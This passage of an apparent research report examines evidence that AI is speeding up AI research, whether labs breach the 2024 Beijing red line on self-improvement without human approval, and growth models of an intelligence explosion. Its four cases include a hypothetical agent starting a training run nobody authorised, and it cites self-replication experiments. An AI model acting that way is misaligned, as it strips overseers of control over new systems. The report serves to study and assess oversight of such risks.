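METR's November update also included open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

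Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI R&D, but a new evaluation is harder to check than a faster program, which can be timed. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard to game and give the people who run it new information, and no program can check all of that in a few seconds.

The way developers train their models helps explain the difference. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score millions of attempts automatically, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use where success is hard to define or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Tasks that can be scored automatically are easier both to train on and to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to overstate how well models do at the rest of the job.

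In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. No model on any task met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

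Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks are not a sample of the daily work of researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The faults it found would still matter in a laboratory. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a reason for caution about every figure in which one copy of a model grades another, including Anthropic's 26%.

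Anthropic's figures on open-ended work are much more favourable. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Epoch tested newer models and still got worse results, so the difference probably comes from how the work was judged. Anthropic counts a session as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Epoch's graders asked whether the work was as good as a colleague's, which is a stricter test because an agent can easily satisfy a request with work that an expert would want to redo.

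Anthropic also tested research judgement directly. It searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude for moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, and found 129. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

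Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision fell into one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. They probably don't err that often. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more important, and Anthropic sensibly calls it an early signal.

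### What ten times the code is worth

These differences between kinds of work are one reason the amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code might mean for that pace.

Suppose a company's researchers produce ten times as much code as they did before AI. They used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results, which AI has not sped up. Kwa estimates their research output with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics. It raises each input to the power of its share of working time and multiplies the results. With equal shares, ten times the code gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the research output. The increase is less than tenfold because researchers still have to decide what the code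 is for and interpret what it showed.

Experiments also need compute, and writing code faster does not provide more of it. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stays the same, 3.2 times the research output makes AI R&D as a whole only 1.9 times faster.

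The code may also be wordier. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could have been from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing a tenfold increase in lines by 1.8 gives about 5.5 times as much working code, which leads to 2.3 times the research output and 1.6 times the overall pace. The full calculation therefore gives a speed-up of between 60% and 90% for a tenfold increase in code.

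Applying the same steps to Anthropic's actual eightfold increase gives 2.8 times the research output and 1.8 times the pace, before any correction for wordiness. After weighing the possible errors, Kwa thinks coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He notes that others at METR disagree.

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that coding can partly stand in for other research work. Kwa checked how much this assumption matters. If coding and other work are poor substitutes, researchers need both and will spend less time coding as it gets easier. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. For an eightfold increase, the result hardly changes, with research output rising by between 2.75 and 2.91 times across a wide range of assumptions.

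This stability happens to hold for the figure of eight, but not for the third quarter's figure of 45, for which the same equations give anything from 3.7 to 12 times the research output. The low end would require researchers to write about 550 times as much code per hour as before, which is hard to believe, while the high end would require them to have given up almost everything except coding. Without knowing how Anthropic's staff spend their time, outsiders can't say much about how far 45 times the code increases research output.

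All these calculations also assume that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Kwa says people at METR have had agents do work that nobody would have done by hand, such as drawing diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

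Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company would never have spent that long on the problem. The value of the fixes therefore depends on how much harm the errors had been causing, rather than on the four years of labour.

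Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them avoids counting lines of code, but people are bad at judging their own speedup. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the survey.

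In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. These can differ, since someone can finish a diagram twenty times faster even if the diagram isn't worth much. According to Kwa, respondents from a wide range of engineering and research jobs reported an average gain of about twofold.

An experiment would be better still, but METR has found that it can no longer run a reliable one. It let developers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbade it on the others. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so results from the remaining volunteers understate how useful it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed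 who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers were probably getting a bigger speed-up than a year earlier, but its data are very weak evidence of how much bigger.

### Are the models themselves improving faster?

If AI is speeding up AI research, the models should be improving faster. METR looked for such a speedup at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

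METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

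The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Unreleased models also greatly affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months after it begins.

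Improvement could speed up for reasons other than AI, such as more compute or staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

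Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The published evidence would support a claim that Anthropic has sped up, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI is the main reason.

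If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supply 60 units of progress a year and compute supplies 40, doubling the total to 200 without extra compute requires 160 units from algorithms, 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

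Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now each be doing ten days of work per day. She notes that staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, although self-reports have been wrong before.

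Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must be to double the overall pace. The formula Kwa uses gives about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around five. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was seeing, which would be around forty times if its staff were about four times as productive. Redwood Research quotes this estimate and disputes it.

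This disagreement affects what Anthropic's figures mean. In April 2026, the company wrote that AI had brought it "well short" of a doubling in its overall pace of progress. Even if staff were four times as productive, that conclusion was easy to reach if a doubling requires a fortyfold increase in productivity, but much less clear if it requires an increase of only 3.5 or five times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to Cotra, who thinks it already has.

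## Does current practice cross the 2024 red line?

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its models improve, while the Beijing signatories' red line concerns human involvement. The signatories wanted no AI system to "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The leading developers still comply on a lenient reading of that line but routinely cross it on a strict one. Much of the difference depends on what counts as approval.

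### What the wording covers

"Able to" could refer to skill, in which case a system crosses the line once it has the skill to improve itself, even if nobody lets it. It could also refer to opportunity, as when a bank manager says that no clerk should be able to move a million pounds without a second signature. The clerk knows how to make the transfer, but the bank's controls prevent it. Or the signatories may have written loosely and meant only that no AI system should actually do these things.

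People have since understood the phrase in different ways. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* describes more than ten models that copied themselves in experiments. Its researchers read the line as a limit on skill and consider this enough to cross the copying half of it. The same page quotes Stuart Russell, one of the Beijing signatories, who would forbid attempts at self-replication whether or not they succeed, because an attempt shows "unacceptable intent". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the red line without the words "able to", which turns it into a rule about acts. The term "AI R&D" doesn't settle the matter either, because it can mean both a capability of an AI system and a way people use one, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out.

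The rest of the statement gives some evidence about which reading is right. In the line on deception, IDAIS refers to a system's "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines, which makes little sense if having the skill already crosses a line. In the line on power-seeking, the signatories wrote that no system should "take actions" of a certain kind, so they could have used similar wording here if they had meant to prohibit only the act. The opportunity reading is consistent with both lines. It also fits the words about approval, because a system doesn't lose a skill when somebody refuses permission. On this reading, a developer whose agents have never started a training run on their own would still have to show that its access controls would stop them from doing so.

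The signatories extended "itself" to include new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The red line therefore doesn't cover an agent that trains a tiny model to test an idea, and much AI research consists of such tests. It would cover an agent that trained a frontier model from start to finish. Partial contributions are harder to classify. If an agent writes most of the training code for its successor while people choose the design, the data and the starting date, it has helped to create the successor but has not created it alone.

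An agent can also improve without training, for instance by rewriting the software that gives it tools and memory. Whether it has improved "itself" depends on whether the AI system includes that software or only the model. (The Fudan researchers copied both.) The red line is also hard to apply to ordinary programs. One of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 mentioned compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler that makes AI software run faster automatically improves an AI system, but nobody wants to ban compilers.

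Tighter wording of the red line would not necessarily help. Another interviewee, a forecaster, said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A regulator could easily check whether a model scores above 90% on some benchmark of research tasks, but a model might score that high without setting off an intelligence explosion, or set one off with a lower score.

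### What counts as approval and assistance

Explicit approval could apply to each step an agent takes, each major training run, or a whole research programme. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using agents, which may take thousands of steps in a night. Approving a whole programme would make the word "explicit" almost meaningless, since a board could cover a year of its agents' work with one resolution. Approving each major training run seems the most sensible reading, because a new system of similar or greater ability usually comes from such a run, and people already have to decide whether to commit the compute.

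In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the Beijing red line to current practice and argue that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless". They point out that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude can "lead" a piece of work even if its supervisor does not understand it. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, people manage by exception, so work goes ahead unless somebody objects. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents.

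When people step in only to handle exceptions, their silence is hard to describe as explicit approval. But Cherny's scale covers software development in general, and a company can manage coding agents this way and still require a person to sign off before it trains a frontier model.

The demand for comprehension goes further than the Beijing text, whose signatories asked for explicit but not informed approval. It is still reasonable, because a signature stops nothing if the engineer would sign whatever the agent produced. Bodkin and colleagues would be satisfied if each key aspect of the work had a responsible person who could explain it without AI help. They don't expect one person to understand a whole project, or anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

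The words "and assistance" have had less attention. Field and colleagues also leave them out. Two months after Beijing, government ministers at the Seoul summit warned of AI systems that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission", but did not mention assistance. Yet these two words matter most for the companies' plans. A company could meet a requirement for approval alone by deciding to automate its research completely, but if people must also assist, a fully automated laboratory breaches the red line even when its owners want it and the law allows it.

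The signatories can hardly have meant to prohibit only systems that lack both approval and assistance, because that would permit an agent to improve itself with the help of one rogue employee and nobody's approval. But someone "without food and water" usually lacks both, so a company might argue that a system with approval but no help is not "without approval and assistance". Assistance presumably means contributing to the research itself, by choosing what to try, correcting mistakes or judging results, since the requirement would be empty if a company could meet it by paying for the electricity.

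### Four cases

The signatories gave no examples. The verdicts below are this report's own interpretation of their wording, and neither the signatories nor any other published source has endorsed them.

Suppose an agent rewrites some training code to make it faster, and an engineer reviews the change before anyone uses it. The engineer has set the task, checked the result and decided to adopt it, so the change has both approval and assistance, even if the rule requires approval of every change. This could breach the red line only on the skill reading, and only if the agent could also do everything else needed to make a better model. If the engineer approved the new code without reading it, the approval would still be explicit, but it would not meet the standard of Bodkin and colleagues.

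In the second case, agents run experiments overnight and a researcher reads a summary in the morning. This breaches the rule if every step needs approval, because nobody approved the individual experiments. It passes if the researcher may approve a whole programme of work. It also passes if only major training runs need approval, because the experiments produce nothing as capable as the agents themselves. The risk arises if the researcher then approves using a successful method in a frontier training run, relying on a summary that an agent wrote, because that approval depends on how accurately the agent described its own work. Anthropic went roughly this far in its experiment on supervising strong models with weak ones.

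Next, suppose that a company orders its agents to run the whole pipeline, from choosing the design and preparing the data to training and testing the model, and a person signs the release. The company has explicitly approved the programme, but no person has helped with the research, so this breaches the requirement of assistance. It also breaches any requirement to approve each training run, because the person signs only after the new system exists, and perhaps after other agents in the company have begun to use it. The case passes only if one approval can cover the whole programme and funding alone counts as assistance.

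In the last case, an agent starts a training run that nobody authorised. If the run would produce a system of similar or greater ability, this breaches every version of the approval requirement. Later approval would not undo the breach, because the agent had no approval when it acted. On the opportunity reading, the developer was in breach before the run began, because its controls left the agent free to start one. If the agent trained only a tiny model, the improvement line would not apply, though the developer should be almost as worried. A failed attempt would breach a rule like Russell's, but not a rule that covers only completed acts.

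Current practice, as far as the developers have described it, lies between the overnight experiments and the complete pipeline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents do long stretches of work that nobody approves step by step, and the companies' staff don't always understand what they approve. But people still take part and decide on the major training runs. So the companies cross the line if every step needs approval, probably cross it in places if approval requires understanding, and do not cross it if a person only has to approve and contribute to each new frontier model. On the skill reading, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it did not yet have a system able to design and develop its own successor. On the opportunity reading, outsiders cannot tell, because it depends on the companies' internal permissions. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, so by their standard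 a company that cannot show its controls work has not met its obligation.

### The 2025 workshop's two thresholds

In early 2025, 20 people attended a two-day workshop on the danger of AI R&D without adequate human control. The resulting paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025), describes the criteria for meaningful human approval as "unclear". Its own wording illustrates the problem, since it states the red line with "able to" in one place and "allowed to" in another. The participants agreed on how the risks might arise, on four recommendations for developers, and on two thresholds for when developers need to have those protections ready, but they did not try to define approval.

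Developers reach the acceleration threshold when AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. For comparison, the participants imagined a developer that would rather lay off half of its engineers and researchers than stop using AI agents. AI systems reach the self-improvement threshold when they could dramatically improve themselves without people or a large amount of compute. The paper offers both thresholds as aids to communication, not precise measurements.

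No company has to choose between losing its agents and losing half its staff, but simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. If agents multiply each staff member's research output by N, a company with agents and half its staff produces N/2 times as much as it would with its full staff and no agents. It should prefer the layoffs if N is greater than two.

Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is ten, which means half the staff with AI would produce five times as much as the full staff without it. The median answer in Anthropic's staff poll of March 2026 was four, which gives twice as much. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited a lower private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was multiplying AI R&D labour by 1.7. On that estimate, half the staff with AI would produce slightly less than the full staff without it (0.85 times as much).

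METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says METR's central estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the rough formula Kwa used, that requires a 2.6-fold gain in labour (1.7 to the power of 1/0.55). Half of that is 1.3, which is enough to pass. But METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast. If AI accounted for 80% of that speed-up, the same formula would give a 1.5-fold gain in labour, which is not enough.

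The formula probably understates the gain because, unlike Cotra's estimate, it leaves out extra training compute. The arithmetic also overstates the output lost to the layoffs. As Cotra points out, ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done as one, so half a team keeps more than half of its output. The company could also choose whom to keep. Anthropic has therefore probably reached the acceleration threshold. The case is weaker for OpenAI, whose published figures mostly show how much its researchers use agents. METR's assessment did not cover other developers.

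The comparison also reflects dependence on AI, which is different from acceleration. Engineers who have not read their own codebase for months would struggle to maintain it without the agents, and their employer might choose the agents for that reason alone. On the other hand, a careful company might keep its people even if output fell somewhat, because it needs them to check the agents' work.

Anthropic's own threshold is harder to reach. Cotra explains that the company will consider it met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, or the company expects it to be, and AI is plausibly the reason. Doubling labour would be enough to meet the workshop's threshold, but by the formula above it would make AI R&D only about 1.5 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position in August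 2026 was that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic could therefore already have passed the workshop's threshold.

Forecasters use stricter versions of the layoff comparison. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "Automated Coder" exists once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues say a "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather have only automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. These tests come closer to measuring whether AI can do the research without people, which matters more for the Beijing requirement of human assistance.

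A regulator can learn little about approval from whether a company has passed the acceleration threshold. A company could pass it while its engineers read every line of code, and a badly supervised agent could start an unauthorised training run at a company that had not passed it. Reaching the threshold may also matter less than people expected. One researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that AI might soon reach any capability threshold people set today, and that this might prove to be "not that big of a deal".

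No published evidence suggests that any developer has reached the self-improvement threshold. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude did none of the company's research work with full autonomy in August 2026, and its agents could use one of the world's largest supplies of compute. But the threshold concerns what AI systems could do, so a developer could reach it without anyone having tried to use a system for self-improvement.

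## Why might automated AI research speed itself up?

If AI systems did all of a developer's research, that research could speed itself up. Better AI systems would enlarge the research workforce, because the developer could run many copies of them and each copy could do more. The larger workforce would then produce better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues illustrate why workforce size matters with the opposite case, suggesting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

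Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

### How many researchers could one company run?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (ten trillion) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, so they count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

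10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands frontier developers now employ. The estimate of tokens in a researcher's day could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top human researcher would need about as much computation as today's models do. It might need far more, but even if a day's work took a hundred times as much, OpenAI could still run 200,000 such researchers. The estimate also assumes that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for its customers. And it counts researchers without measuring how much they would get done. Twenty million of them might get in one another's way, or wait for the same experiments to finish.

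This workforce could grow without any new chips. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and a substantial part comes from better software. Chan and colleagues conclude that once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. They estimate that the United States took seven decades to expand its own research workforce that much.

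### The growth equation

To work out what a growing workforce does to the pace of progress, researchers have borrowed an equation from economics. Charles Jones introduced this type of model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If this year's software matches last year's performance with a third of the training compute, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is the amount of research labour, whether from people or AI systems.

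The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ, so if λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role clearer, because it gives the growth rate, or the proportional improvement per month:

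growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time the software gets twice as good. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that historical studies of software and AI find this kind of slowdown once they hold labour constant. In this model, AI software has kept improving at a steady rate because developers kept adding researchers.

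Full automation changes this because better software supplies more labour. The simplest assumption is that E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, this is true by definition, since the same chips can run proportionally more AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a model, a higher A gives better researchers rather than more of them. E = kA then requires that doubling training efficiency raise E as much as doubling the number of researchers would, which Chan and colleagues call a potentially questionable assumption.

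Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though AI systems are doing all the research. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this condition in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), assuming that AI has taken over all of the research. Their r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort yields one and a half doublings of quality, and therefore of the AI workforce, which is more than the one doubling needed for the next round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar balance as a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists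 use for a disease, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person.

### One case that accelerates and one that fades

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their central case, so r is about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

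For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would then be at least ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take at most about five weeks.

With less favourable exponents, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the last.

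| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| First doubling of A | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 75 months |

The first developer takes a year and a half to make its software 512 times as good as it was at the start. The second developer takes more than six years to achieve the same improvement, and by then its growth rate has dropped to less than a third of today's.

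Both calculations start when AI takes over all the research, and neither includes a date for this. They also start at today's pace, which leaves out any initial jump from automation. With r at 0.8, progress after such a jump could still be much faster than today for some years before slowing down.

In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months. Software quality therefore becomes infinite two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed. Nobody should expect this to happen, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field does. He treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must change the trend before that date. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which describes the early spread of an animal population well until food runs short.

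He also shows that acceleration doesn't have to lead to infinity. If the speed of improvement were proportional to A · log(A) instead of a power of A, progress would still outrun any exponential, but A would stay finite at every date. The power law is a convenient choice, and the available data are far too weak to tell it from its neighbours. (Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also has to exceed 1 for acceleration in this model.)

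### Where the estimates of r come from

The exponents in the central case are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill, published by Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, they estimated the growth in research effort from the number of papers published each year, and took the rate of software improvement from earlier studies.

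The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the estimate for language models is the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade.

They also tried a method that does without papers. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill estimated these for OpenAI since late 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. In logarithms, these rates are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves one-third for staff:

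r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So one method puts r clearly above 1 and the other puts it just below. (Allowing for a shortage of compute for experiments could cut all these estimates to a third, a problem that belongs with the other possible brakes on progress.)

Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. They leave out people who train models and never publish, and they miss ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. Chan and colleagues, who describe the measure as a count of authors, point out that the error could be in either direction. If a researcher defines the field too narrowly and neighbouring fields grew more slowly, the true r is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill think this is plausible for their OpenAI figures, because OpenAI uses ideas from academic research,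 which has grown more slowly than the company.

The measure of software quality is no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate for each field and had to assume that progress had been steady. They suspect that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up.

The largest problem with these estimates is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period they cover. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the improvement that extra compute does not explain, but some software works well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when trained with a lot of compute and much smaller gains with little. Some of what is counted as software progress may therefore have depended on the extra chips. If so, the true r would be lower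 in a software-driven intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays roughly constant.

Cunningham and colleagues take this objection seriously but also offer a reply. Developers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger training runs because they knew the runs would keep growing. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

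The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also unrealistically high, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill have only one growth trend per field, so they can't separate λ from β, but they hope that the ratio of the two is still about right.

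Knowing the correct ratio r would show whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between the exponents λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to 1, β falls to 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With the same r and λ at 0.8, it takes 28 months. The central case therefore probably overstates the speed, but only moderately.

A lower r makes a much bigger difference. With λ at 1 and r at 1.07, the bottom of the interval for language models, the same tenfold speed-up takes nearly eight years. Progress accelerates in that case, but few people would call it an explosion. An r slightly above 1 is therefore much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than the simple threshold suggests.

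Even with perfect data about the past, the equation itself would be in doubt. Economists have checked it against economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce could grow a hundredfold in a year. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can achieve. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

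### More researchers or better ones?

A more efficient AI system gives a developer more researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the standard model an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the difference between having more copies and having more intelligent ones with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic. Infinitely many copies of it would arguably have had little effect on the world.

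Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point about people in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI system does per unit of compute, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

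Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for progress to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the developer gets more work done on the tasks that AI can do, but people still limit the pace of the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips are spread across all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli's model therefore has two versions of r, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates.

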